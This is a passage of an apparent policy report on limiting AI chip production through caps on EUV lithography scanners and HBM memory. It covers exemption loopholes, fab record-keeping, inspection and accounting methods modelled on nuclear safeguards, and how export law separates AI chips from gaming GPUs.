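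The December 2024 rule also restricts the machines that etch TSVs. It defines them by measurable features, such as the ability to make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. Memory makers already state HBM capacity in terms of TSVs, so a regulator could use the same unit to check whether a company's declared HBM output is plausible.

The HBM definition still appeared to be in force in late 2026. A new US rule on AI data centres took effect on 19 November (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The rule covers advanced chips but expressly excludes the HBM entry (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That exclusion would make little sense if the entry no longer existed.

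US law has also used HBM to sort finished chips. The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes a test in a January 2025 rule that requires packaged chips without HBM to have fewer than 35 billion transistors in 2027, or fewer than 40 billion from 2029.

These rules show that lawyers can define HBM and exporters can count it. But they have only been used to decide where HBM may go. A worldwide limit on HBM production would need inspectors at the memory makers.

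### What memory makers would want to do

Memory makers would have less reason to resist an HBM limit in 2026 than a few years earlier, when HBM was the more profitable product. The newsletter mkwsemiconductors puts the price of HBM3 at about six times that of DDR5. Since HBM3 needs three times the wafer area, it would bring in twice as much revenue per wafer, though stacking and testing costs offset some of the difference. According to Chiam and colleagues, that advantage had largely gone by March 2026 because ordinary DRAM had become expensive while contracts held HBM prices down.

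Forecasts for SK hynix suggest that ordinary DRAM had come to bring in more revenue per wafer than HBM. Garg reports that analysts expected the company's 2026 revenue to include $147 billion from ordinary DRAM and $28.7 billion from HBM, which would make HBM 16% of its DRAM revenue. If HBM used a quarter of its DRAM wafers, an ordinary wafer would bring in about 1.7 times as much as an HBM wafer. SK hynix is ahead of its rivals in HBM, so it may well use more than a quarter, which would make the difference larger.

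At those prices, a memory maker could obey an HBM limit and lose little or no money. It might even earn more by using the wafers for server memory, but phone buyers would then benefit less than the conversion table suggests.

The better the limit protected phones and PCs, the more a memory maker could earn by secretly exceeding it. More ordinary DRAM would bring its price down, while AI companies short of HBM would offer more for each stack. Chiam and colleagues already expected that buyers would have to pay more for extra HBM when contracts came up for negotiation in 2027. Inspections would therefore matter most after ordinary DRAM prices had started to fall.

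## Would exempting some scanners, fabs or firms work?

A regulator could cap ASML's deliveries but exempt scanners that chipmakers promise to use for phone chips. This would help phone buyers but probably do little to limit AI. A chipmaker could keep its promise by moving its phone work onto the exempt scanners, then use its old ones to print AI chips. Exempting whole fabs has the same weakness, though the switch takes longer. Exempting memory makers keeps the extra scanners from printing AI processors, but they could still print HBM. To close these loopholes, a regulator would have to limit the use of all scanners, old and new, for AI, which takes far more monitoring.

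### How easily scanner time moves

A fab can easily switch a scanner between products made on the same node. To go from a phone processor to an AI accelerator, the fab loads a different mask and recipe (the settings for light dose, focus and alignment) without modifying the scanner. Chipmakers do not seem to publish how long the change takes, but they must make it all the time, because a single N3 product needs about 20 EUV masks.

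The bigger decision is which customer gets the wafers, and TSMC can change that within weeks. Patel saw Google's TPU allocation go up several times in six weeks in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Amazon's chip unit had gained 3-nanometre capacity after sending TSMC more AI designs.

TSMC also moves machines between nodes. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that 85 to 90% of the tools are common to N7, N5, N3 and the newer N2. TSMC was then using N7 capacity to support N5 and converting N5 capacity to N3. Wei said this was "not free, but it's much easier" because the tools are shared. *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, reports that TSMC was still converting 5-nanometre tools in October 2026.

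A single wafer can be processed in more than one fab. Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC is sending some N3 process layers to other fabs to free capacity. They do not say which layers, so it is possible that none of them use EUV.

Moving between logic and DRAM is much harder. Patel attributes this more to the deposition and etching machines than to the scanner, because each type of process needs a different mix of those machines.

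Chip designers also find it hard to change manufacturers. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei estimated that switching takes about five years, including making test chips, building new capacity and reaching full production. He has an interest in making it sound difficult, but Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, which urges customers to support TSMC's rivals, also says that getting a chip to work on another company's process takes years.

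New fabs also take years to start production. Wei said in January 2026, as Stratechery quotes him, that a fab takes two to three years to build, so the money TSMC spent in 2026 would add almost nothing that year and only a little in 2027. TSMC had completed the building for its second Arizona fab by July 2025, but in October 2026 it was still installing machines there for production in the third quarter of 2027.

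| Move | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the mask on a scanner | probably minutes | inference from how often fabs must do it |
| Giving more wafers to a chip already in production | weeks to agree; the chips follow months later | Patel, on Google's TPUs; Epoch AI's production lag |
| Bringing a new design to a node | more than a year | Patel |
| Moving work to another fab of the same firm | no published time, but TSMC already does it | Chiam and colleagues |
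| Moving a chip to another manufacturer | about five years | Wei, on TSMC's 2026 call |
| Moving an installed scanner to another site | probably many months | inference from Patel's account of deliveries |
| Refitting a logic fab for DRAM | long, with no published time | Patel |
| Building a fab | two to three years | Patel; Wei, in Stratechery |

The moves that would help a chipmaker get around an exemption are mostly near the top of the table.

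### How an exempt scanner frees an old one for AI

Suppose a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms, has 100 scanners and uses 40 for AI chips and 60 for phone and other chips. A cap stops it from buying more, but the regulator lets it have 20 exempt scanners that may print only phone chips.

| | Before the exemption | What the regulator intends | What the foundry can do |
|---|---|---|---|
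| Old scanners printing AI chips | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Old scanners printing other chips | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Exempt scanners printing phone chips | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total for AI | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Total for other chips | 60 | 80 | 60 |

The foundry moves phone chip production from 20 of its old scanners to the exempt ones, then uses the old scanners to make AI chips. Its AI output rises by half and its output of other chips stays the same. Even daily inspections of the exempt scanners would miss the shift, because inspectors would find only phone masks there.

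The foundry could repeat this with each new batch until it had no phone work left on its old scanners. With 60 exempt scanners, it could use all 100 old ones for AI, two and a half times as many as at the start.

This understates the problem because it assumes that all scanners are equally fast. ASML rates its recent scanners at nearly twice the speed of an early model, so in the extreme case 20 new scanners could replace 39 old ones in making phone chips. The number of old scanners making AI chips could then rise from 40 to 79, almost doubling AI chip output.

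The exemption would still help phone buyers, because without it AI companies might outbid phone makers for the same 20 old scanners, leaving 40 for other chips. With the exemption, other chips would keep 60 scanners, and AI would still get 60. So the exemption can protect phone buyers only by undoing most of the cap's effect on AI.

AI companies might even finance exempt scanners that print only phone chips, in return for time on the old machines. Patel says Nvidia, Amazon and Google already pay TSMC in advance to expand capacity.

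Worldwide, the exemption could postpone the cap's effect on AI for years. In the earlier model, 365 scanners are working in 2027. If ASML delivered all its planned scanners after that on condition that they print no AI chips, AI would not outgrow the old scanners until 2029 with demand doubling every year, or 2031 with demand growing by 40% a year. Until then, the result would be much the same as having no cap, as long as logic and DRAM makers could each rearrange their own work between old and new scanners.

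Limiting the exempt scanners to an older node would not help much. If TSMC used the exempt scanners for N5 phone chips, it could convert its old N5 scanners to N3 and print AI chips on those. TSMC is already doing this kind of conversion, so it would only have to do more of it.

### Exempting a whole fab

A regulator could instead exempt a fab that makes no AI chips. A whole fab is easier to inspect than a few scanners on a busy production line, because the same rule covers everything that enters or leaves the building. But a firm with several fabs can still move phone chip production into the exempt one and use the freed capacity in its other fabs for AI chips.

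TSMC's customers are already making a similar move without an exemption. Phone makers are switching from N3 to N2, which is partly why Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take nearly all of N3 in 2027. If a regulator had exempted TSMC's first N2 fabs because they would mainly serve phones, those fabs would have printed mostly Apple chips in 2026, as Patel says they did, while AI companies took over N3 capacity elsewhere.

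The fabs would not have kept making mainly phone chips for long, either. Patel expects Apple's share of N2 to fall to about half in 2027 and much lower after that, and says the first customer for A16, a variant of N2, is an AI company. The exemption would therefore need a lasting ban on AI work. The ban would also have to cover unfinished wafers, or a firm could print some layers of an AI chip in the exempt fab and finish it elsewhere.

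The main advantage of a fab exemption is the delay before it takes effect. If a regulator exempted only fabs that did not yet exist, no phone work could move into them for two to three years. But TSMC's next 3-nanometre fabs are already well under way. NOWnews reports that one in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2027 and another there a year later, and that one in Japan is also due in 2028. If the regulator exempted these fabs for phone chips, TSMC could start moving work into them as soon as they opened.

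### Exempting memory makers

An exemption for memory makers is harder to abuse in one respect, because a DRAM fab cannot easily print processors. If SK hynix or Micron received 20 exempt scanners, AI companies could not use those scanners, or the old ones they replaced, to get more accelerator dies. The scanners would add to the supply of memory, which phone and PC makers lacked most in 2026.

A memory maker could use the exemption to make more HBM by printing ordinary DRAM on the exempt scanners and HBM on its old ones, the same switch a foundry could make. Twenty scanners can print about 2.4 million DRAM wafers a year with five EUV layers each. At Patel's figure of 170,000 wafers a gigawatt, that is enough for nearly 14 gigawatts of Rubin systems. The exemption would also remove DRAM's share of an AI system's EUV use, about 40%, from the cap.

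AI companies would still need processors to go with the memory. They could get more from the capped foundries by outbidding phone makers, as they could under a cap with no exemptions. Phone buyers might then find memory plentiful and fast processors scarce.

The exemption is harder to write because Samsung is both a memory maker and a foundry. Patel says Samsung makes a new AI chip for Nvidia, and Chiam and colleagues list two Tesla chips among its recent orders. Exempting Samsung as a company would therefore exempt some AI processors. The regulator could exempt only Samsung's memory fabs, but would then have to check that the exempt scanners stayed there. Checking should be feasible, since moving a scanner takes months and is hard to hide.

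The rule would also need to cover sales of fabs and scanners. Patel mentions that Micron, short of space, bought a Taiwanese fab that had made older kinds of chips. Without limits on such sales, an AI chipmaker that offered enough money could buy an exempt firm's fab or scanners and get around the cap.

A regulator could also exempt logic firms that make no AI chips, such as a newcomer that serves only phone companies. Phone designers would then move to the newcomer, and TSMC would sell the freed capacity to AI customers. If Wei is right that changing manufacturers takes about five years, the exemption would increase AI chip production only slowly, and it would take years to help phone buyers.

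### Setting a quota for AI across all scanners

The displacement in these examples happens because nobody limits what the old scanners print. A product quota would limit AI's total passes across all scanners. In the foundry example, the regulator could hold AI to the 40 scanners' worth of capacity it started with, or about 24 million passes a year, on whichever machines the foundry chose. If the foundry then bought 20 more scanners, it would have 80 scanners' worth of capacity for other chips, which is what the regulator wanted from the exemption.

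The quota would have to cover every company that runs EUV. If it covered only TSMC, AI designers would have a reason to move to Samsung or Intel, and phone designers could take their place at TSMC. It would also have to cover HBM, or treat memory separately.

A worldwide quota from the start of 2027 would be harder to monitor than the 20-scanner exemption. An inspector enforcing the exemption has to watch 20 machines, while inspectors enforcing the quota would need reliable figures for 315 to 365 machines and some way to tell which passes were for AI.

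| Exemption | Can a chipmaker still free old scanners for AI? | What the regulator must monitor |
|---|---|---|
| New scanners for phone chips | yes, almost as soon as they are working | the exempt scanners |
| A fab that makes no AI chips | yes, once the firm can move phone work there | everything that enters and leaves the fab |
| Memory makers | yes for HBM, no for processors | where the scanners are, and any sales of fabs or scanners |
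| All non-AI chips, under a quota for AI | no, if the quota covers every firm | all scanners, by product |

The regulator could repair the scanner exemption by requiring the foundry to raise its non-AI output by as much as the exempt scanners can make. In the example, the foundry would have to go from 60 scanners' worth to 80. If it switched 20 old scanners to AI, it would still be at 60 and so in breach. But the regulator could discover this only by knowing what all 120 scanners had printed, so the repaired exemption would in effect be a quota again.

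The output rule is also harder to enforce when people are buying fewer phones. In a year like 2026, an honest foundry might use its exempt scanners for phone chips and still make fewer phone chips overall. The regulator would have to decide whether to punish it, and a foundry that had switched scanners to AI chips would also blame weak demand.

### What could slow the switch to AI

Masks would not do much to slow a fab's switch to AI chips. A new AI chip needs a new set of masks, and Patel says designs for a new node have to start more than a year ahead. But TSMC already makes Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's accelerators on N3, so it can print more of them with the masks it has or order copies.

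Customer contracts are a stronger limit, but TSMC could still move some wafers to AI companies without breaking them. According to Patel, Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% more than it needed and cut back during the year, and TSMC may start giving it less than it asks for. The exemption would not require TSMC to break a contract either, because Apple would get the same chips, made on different scanners.

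Packaging may delay the switch longer. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing, but in July Wei told investors that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Demand still exceeded supply in October. If TSMC had switched 20 scanners to AI that year, some of the extra dies might have sat in storage waiting to be packaged.

This limit probably would not last, because companies can add packaging faster than they can build fabs. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, so it would have reason to build more if it expected to print more AI dies. Nvidia has already used Amkor, an outside packaging company, for some chips. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that Intel is preparing to expand its own packaging method, EMIB-T, for products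 due in 2027, and that Wei hints TSMC would help customers who chose Intel and could not get enough capacity.

HBM is likely to be the tightest limit. The 20 scanners that the foundry switched to AI could print the processors for about 10 gigawatts a year. Those systems would need about 1.7 million DRAM wafers, nearly as many as Samsung reportedly uses for all its HBM. The foundry cannot make these wafers, so AI customers short of HBM might want only part of its new capacity. Exempting memory makers as well would weaken that limit, and the two exemptions together could let AI grow faster than either would alone.

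## Could EUV use be counted product by product?

A regulator could probably count EUV use product by product, because fabs already keep most of the records it would need. A fab has to know which mask each scanner used on which wafer, or it could not work out why a batch of chips failed. Adding up those exposures by product would be simple. Verifying the records would be harder, because the company that keeps them also wants to print more AI chips. No regulator appears to count EUV use this way today, so the evidence comes from equipment standards, nuclear inspections and proposals for AI treaties.

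### What a fab already records

Wafers travel through a fab in batches called lots, and software called the manufacturing execution system (MES) tracks them. *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (2017) describes how the MES directs an automated transport system to take each lot to its next machine, or to a storage unit if that machine is busy.

Masks have a similar system. SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, publishes standards for how machines exchange data with a fab's central computer. One of them, *Specification for Reticle and Pod Management (RPMS)*, first published in 2001, sets out how scanners, mask-inspection machines and mask stores identify each mask, check that it is the right one and track how much the fab uses it. According to Kontron AIS, which sells factory software, RPMS does for masks what two other standards do for wafer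 carriers and single wafers. These standards show what the machines can report, but not how long each fab keeps the data.

The recipe for each exposure has to match the product too. *A new CP-approach for a parallel machine scheduling problem with time constraints* (2019) deals with fabs that keep correcting their recipes during production. These corrections work only if a scanner processes two lots of the same type within a set time of each other. To schedule lots this way, a fab must know what each scanner printed and when.

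Less is publicly known about the scanners' own logs. But ASML has published the total number of wafers its EUV scanners have exposed, so it must get counts from its customers in some form.

| Record | What it shows | Use in an EUV account |
|---|---|---|
| Mask identity | which chip design and layer the mask is for | assigns an exposure to a product |
| Wafer lot | which wafers are in the batch | gives the number of wafers |
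| Recipe | the scanner's settings for that layer | confirms the step; the settings can stay secret |
| Scanner log | what the machine exposed and when | gives a total to check the other records against |
| MES | each lot's route through the fab | joins the other records together |

### One month in an invented fab

The account for each product needs three numbers:

EUV passes = wafers started × EUV layers per wafer + rework

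If a pattern comes out badly, the fab can strip off the resist and print the layer again. This rework adds another pass. AI's share of EUV use is the number of passes for all AI products divided by the total number the fab makes, including those on test wafers.

The fab below, its layer counts and its 2% rework rate are invented. The fab makes an AI accelerator, a phone processor on a version of the process with fewer EUV layers, and a gaming graphics chip (GPU) on an older node.

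| Product | Wafers started | EUV layers | Wafers × layers | Rework | All passes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator | 12,000 | 20 | 240,000 | 4,800 | 244,800 | 42% |
| Phone processor | 15,000 | 16 | 240,000 | 4,800 | 244,800 | 42% |
| Gaming GPU | 5,000 | 14 | 70,000 | 1,400 | 71,400 | 12% |
| Test wafers | | | | | 19,000 | 3% |
| Total | 32,000 | | 550,000 | 11,000 | 580,000 | |

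About 12 scanners could do this work at Patel's rate. The accelerator takes 42% of the passes but only 37.5% of the wafers, so a regulator who counted only wafers would underestimate AI's use of EUV. If the regulator also classified the gaming GPU as an AI chip, AI's share would rise to 55%, a bigger change than any likely counting error would cause in this example.

The formula works only when production is steady, because a wafer spends weeks or months in the fab. If the fab had started making accelerators that month and each wafer had been through a third of its EUV layers, the formula would give 240,000 passes before rework, but the scanners would have made only 80,000. Counting each pass when it happens is safer, with the formula used as a check over a longer period.

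### How much detail to collect

The fab could report only how many wafers it processed for each product and how many EUV layers each product has. In the example, this report would be three lines a month, but it would be easy to falsify. If the fab claimed that the accelerator had 16 EUV layers instead of 20, it would hide about 49,000 passes, and AI's apparent share would fall from 42% to 34%.

Reporting how often the fab used each mask would prevent this. Each of the accelerator's 20 EUV layers needs its own mask, and the fab should use each mask about 12,240 times that month, including rework. If one layer's count were much higher than the others, inspectors could ask why. They would have to combine the counts for all copies of a mask, because a busy fab may own several. They would also need a rule for masks that carry more than one chip design, such as dividing the passes among the designs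 by area.

The most detailed option is to log every exposure, with its wafer, mask, scanner and time. This would make falsely reported rework easier to find. If the fab doubled the phone chip's reported rework to 4%, it could hide the EUV passes for 240 accelerator wafers. In the log, real rework would appear as the same layer printed twice on the same wafer, while an accelerator wafer would show 20 different layers.

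| Level of detail | Records a month in the example | Cheating inspectors could find | Cheating they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers by product | 3 totals | large errors in wafer numbers, if they count wafers | false layer counts |
| Masks by product | at least 50 use counts | false layer counts; unusual use of one mask | false rework spread evenly over a set; mislabelled masks |
| Each exposure | 580,000 | false rework; wafers with missing or extra layers | mislabelled masks; dies sold for another use |

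The amount of data is manageable, since at Patel's rate all the world's EUV scanners made fewer than 500,000 passes a day in 2026. As a reasonable compromise, fabs could report mask totals every month and keep the exposure log for inspectors to sample.

### Ways to cheat, and how to check

A fab could put a phone chip's identity number on an accelerator's masks. Its software would then record the accelerator wafers as phone wafers, at every level of detail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a similar case with AI servers, in which three men linked to the server maker Super Micro were indicted for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and checking its labels for tampering.

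Inspectors could check a mask's pattern by having the fab's inspection machines image a few small areas and compare them with images taken when the fab first declared the mask.

Inspectors could also look at the wafers. A wafer holds about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres, but at most about 80 dies that fill the scanner's whole field, and inspectors could see that difference without knowing the design. The difference would be smaller for an accelerator built from many small dies, so an expert would have to examine the circuits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says phone chips are easy to tell from current AI chips, which have a lot of HBM and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. The HBM is added after the wafer stage, but the die already has the circuits that will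 connect to it.

Inspectors would not need to sample many wafers. Suppose that 600 (4%) of the 15,000 wafers declared as phone chips are really accelerators. If inspectors examine 75 wafers at random each month, the chance that they miss every false one in the first month is 0.96^75, or about 5%, so they have a 95% chance of catching the fab. If only 1% of the wafers were false, that chance would be 53% in the first month and 95% by the end of the fourth. This works only if the fab cannot predict which wafers inspectors will choose or swap them before the inspection.

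A fab could also use a set of masks that it never declared. The price of blank EUV masks would not deter it, since 20 cost only about $2 million. If an outside company made the masks, the fab's orders would reveal them. Some chipmakers make their own masks, but a regulator could count their purchases of blanks.

The better check is to compare the scanners' total passes with the number needed for the declared products. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a similar check for data centres, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden project. If the invented fab's scanners made 580,000 passes and its declared products accounted for 575,000, the other 5,000 would be enough for 250 accelerator wafers. Chiam and colleagues' figures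 for Nvidia's Rubin imply about 6.4 accelerators per wafer, so the fab could have hidden at most about 1,600 accelerators.

The total has to come from a counter the fab cannot alter. ASML already services the scanners, so its engineers could read the counters, although ASML would then be policing its own customers. Inspectors could not estimate the total from the number of scanners. At the 220 wafers an hour ASML advertises for one recent model, the same 12 machines could make about 1.7 million passes a month, nearly three times what the fab declared.

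Building a secret fab is not currently a realistic way around these checks, since Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide.

False scrap could help a fab evade a limit on chips but not a limit on EUV passes, because a pass counts whether or not the wafer works. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests that inspectors could check that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips. Under that rule, a fab could falsely report 5% of its accelerator wafers as failures and secretly sell about 3,800 accelerators a month. The drawback of limiting passes instead is that a fab could legally make more AI chips from the same number of passes by improving its yield.

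Packaging output is a useful check on both false scrap and mislabelled masks. The 12,000 accelerator wafers would make about 77,000 accelerators, which need about 614,000 HBM stacks at eight each. Hiding 600 more wafers would add about 31,000 stacks, or 5%. A normal change in yield could explain an increase that small, so packaging records would reveal large frauds more reliably than small ones.

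The hardest case is a die that the fab reports correctly but somebody uses for another purpose. If a data centre bought gaming GPUs for AI work, the EUV account would still be accurate. Avellar and Grunewald discuss comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business, but give this check their lowest rating for effectiveness.

EUV use is harder to assign for ordinary DRAM, because the chips can be used for AI without anyone cheating. A memory maker could count HBM's passes by mask, but the same ordinary DRAM die can go into a phone or an AI server, and the fab may not know which when it prints the wafer. A regulator would have to use sales records to assign ordinary DRAM's passes to AI afterwards.

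Inspectors could use whistleblower programmes and interviews as well as measurements. Scher and Thiergart think these are likely to work well and note that they have strong precedents. A fab that ran a secret product for months would need mask makers, engineers and packaging staff to keep quiet about it.

### What nuclear inspectors accept as an error

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a long-established method for checking this kind of account. It inspects civilian nuclear sites to make sure that nobody diverts material to weapons. Operators divide their sites into areas and record everything that enters or leaves each one. At the end of a period they count what is there and calculate the "material unaccounted for":

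starting stock + additions − removals − ending stock

The invented fab could do the same with wafers. Suppose it had 60,000 in process at the start of the month, began 32,000, finished 31,000 and scrapped 600. It should have 60,400 left. If inspectors found only 60,250 in the machines and storage units, 150 wafers would be missing, enough for nearly 1,000 accelerators. The IAEA also compares one site's shipping records with the next site's receiving records, which would help when a chipmaker sends unfinished wafers to another fab.

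The IAEA's glossary distinguishes between items, such as fuel assemblies, and bulk material, such as powder or liquid. The number of items should match the records exactly, and inspectors investigate if it does not. The measured amount of bulk material never matches exactly, because every measurement has some error. The expected error (one standard deviation) is 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that recovers plutonium from used fuel, 4% in separate scrap stores and 25% in waste stores.

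Wafers, masks and passes can all be counted individually, so an account of EUV use could in principle be more exact than an account of nuclear material. Given the high figures for scrap and waste, however, a regulator should require fabs to identify and destroy scrapped wafers under supervision instead of accepting an estimate of their number.

Small counting errors matter less for EUV than for plutonium. At a plant that handles 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 50 kilograms, enough for several bombs. This is part of why critics such as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, think large plants will always tempt governments that want a secret weapon. A 1% error in the world's EUV passes would hide enough passes to make chips for 0.7 to 0.9 gigawatts of AI systems a year, or about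 4% of estimated production in 2026. That is tolerable if the aim is to slow the growth of AI computing as a whole, but more worrying if the aim is to stop any single secret project, since one buyer could get all of those chips.

An EUV inspector would also have time to catch a diversion. The IAEA sets a "detection time", the longest that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. Epoch AI puts the lag between logic die and finished accelerator at 10 to 16 weeks, so a monthly account could expose a hidden batch before anyone installed it in a data centre.

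### Keeping trade secrets

Even a truthful fab would have good reasons to withhold its records. Its recipes took years to develop, and customers who knew its yields could better judge what price to demand. Its production volumes would also reveal customers' plans. In the example, 15,000 wafers with 540 working processors each make about 8 million phone processors, so a rival phone maker who saw the records could estimate the size of a launch months ahead. Under a worldwide cap, the inspectors might also come from a country with competing chipmakers.

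The account does not need the most sensitive data. It can leave out recipe settings, as well as yields if it counts passes, and the fab could replace product names with codes. At a government's request, the IAEA can already draw a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step and measure what goes in and out without seeing how the step works. A fab's scanners could be treated as such an area.

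Customer volumes are harder to hide because they are the numbers the regulator wants. One answer is a sealed log, which the fab keeps but cannot change without being caught. At the end of each day, the fab would run its records through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and give the code to the regulator. Any later change to the records would produce a different code. Before hashing, the fab would add a random number to each record. Otherwise, someone could work out a simple entry such as "12,000 wafers" by hashing every likely figure until one matched the code.

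*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a log like this, designed for a possible nuclear disarmament of North Korea. The government would commit to a full list of its sites at the start and reveal them one by one as negotiations progressed. The entries form a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. The holder can prove that a single entry was in the original list without revealing the others. For the invented fab's 580,000 exposures, the proof for one record would take about 20 hashes.

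The fab must not choose which records to open. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests using public random numbers to choose which missile silos a government must show to be empty. The same method could select exposures and wafers for inspection.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A government could use them to show that its warheads were within a treaty limit. In the same way, a fab could show that AI chips took up no more than 42% of its EUV passes without revealing how many chips any customer bought.

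If the fab gives an accelerator mask a phone chip's number, the sealed log will preserve the false entry, so somebody still has to examine masks and wafers and check that the counters are working. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that equipment for monitoring AI chips should aim to make tampering visible, as the IAEA does, because making it impossible is unrealistic. That aim would suit scanner counters too, since inspectors would at least know where to look if a seal were broken.

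Independent auditors could do this work under confidentiality agreements, but the profession would have to be created. Avellar and Grunewald note that no system exists for accrediting outside auditors even for chip exports. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) favours software that monitors declared AI research and calls in a person only when necessary. For an EUV account, software inside the fab could similarly compare the logs and show auditors only the entries that do not match.

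| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| Tracking masks and wafers by number | fabs use it for production |
| Seals, cameras and visiting inspectors | the IAEA uses them at nuclear sites |
| Hash commitments | established cryptography; proposed for treaties |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of totals | proposed for warheads |
| Accredited auditors for AI chips | proposed for exports |
| Fab inspections to limit AI chips | proposed; "medium" readiness, according to Barnett and colleagues |

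Barnett and colleagues use "medium" to mean that the idea would need significant effort to put into practice. Few proposals for AI treaties go into this much detail about fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which six would track chip production and only three include fab inspections. The draft treaty would start monitoring at fabrication and cover HBM, logic chips, testing and packaging, but it leaves the methods to an annex that nobody has written.

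There should be few enough EUV scanners to monitor. The world has only a few hundred, while the IAEA has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals in place, according to the draft treaty's commentary. A regulator could begin with monthly mask totals and sampled wafers, which need no new cryptography, and add sealed logs later. The companies would have to agree to let inspectors in, or their governments would have to make them.

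## Where does an AI chip end and a consumer chip begin?

A fab's records can show how many EUV passes were used to make each chip design, but not whether the design is an AI chip. In the invented fab, AI's share of EUV use was 42% or 55%, depending on how the regulator classified one gaming graphics chip (GPU). A count by product therefore needs a definition of an AI chip. Gaming GPUs are the hardest case for any definition because they do the same kind of arithmetic as AI accelerators.

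No single technical test cleanly separates AI chips from consumer chips. But gaming GPUs probably use only 2 to 5% of the world's EUV passes, so drawing the line slightly wrong would do little harm unless AI companies could order large numbers of exempt chips.

### One die, three products

Nvidia sells the same large die, the GB202, to gamers, designers and data centres. The figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications. Computing speed is in trillions of 4-bit operations a second.

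| Product | Sold for | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5090 | gaming | 32 gigabytes | 1,792 gigabytes a second | 1,676 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | design and AI work at a desk | 96 gigabytes | 1,792 gigabytes a second | about 2,000 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | data centres | 96 gigabytes | about 1,600 gigabytes a second | about 2,000 |

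The server card has three times the memory of the gaming card but is only about a fifth faster, and its memory bandwidth is lower. All three use GDDR7 graphics memory instead of HBM.

Products that use Nvidia's GB202 die need the same masks and the same number of EUV passes. Nvidia can decide which product a die will become after the fab has printed and tested it, by switching off some of its circuits and choosing how much memory to put beside it. An inspector at the scanner therefore couldn't tell which products a GB202 wafer would become. A regulator would have to put the whole design in one category or divide its EUV passes between categories later, using Nvidia's sales records.

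### How US export law measures a chip

The most developed legal definition is in US export law, under the heading 3A090. It uses two measures, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out in full:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

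MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula doubles the number because the industry counts each step as two operations. It also multiplies by the bit length, the size of the numbers the chip is working with, so that a maker can't inflate a chip's speed by quoting it for smaller numbers or hide it by quoting it for larger ones. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

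Performance density counts only the area of logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. It is meant to catch small but efficient chips, which data centre operators could otherwise buy in larger numbers to get the same computing power.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
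| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations a second, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros. The rule doesn't allow this shortcut, so the relevant speed is 1,676 trillion. Nvidia already counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so this speed doesn't need doubling. Multiplying 1,676 by 4, because these are 4-bit operations, gives a TPP of 6,704, well over the 4,800 line. The die measures about 750 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 8.9.

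A chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" falls outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. The RTX 5080, the next card down, has a TPP of about 3,600 and a density of about 9.5, which would put it in the stricter category if it were a data-centre card. Because it is a gaming card, 3A090 does not cover it.

This can mean that a slower chip meets the definition when a faster one does not. Nvidia's L4, a data-centre card, and its RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, use the same die design. Only the L4 meets the definition, although its TPP is about 1,940 and the RTX 4070 Ti's is about 2,570.

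### The RTX 4090 and its Chinese version

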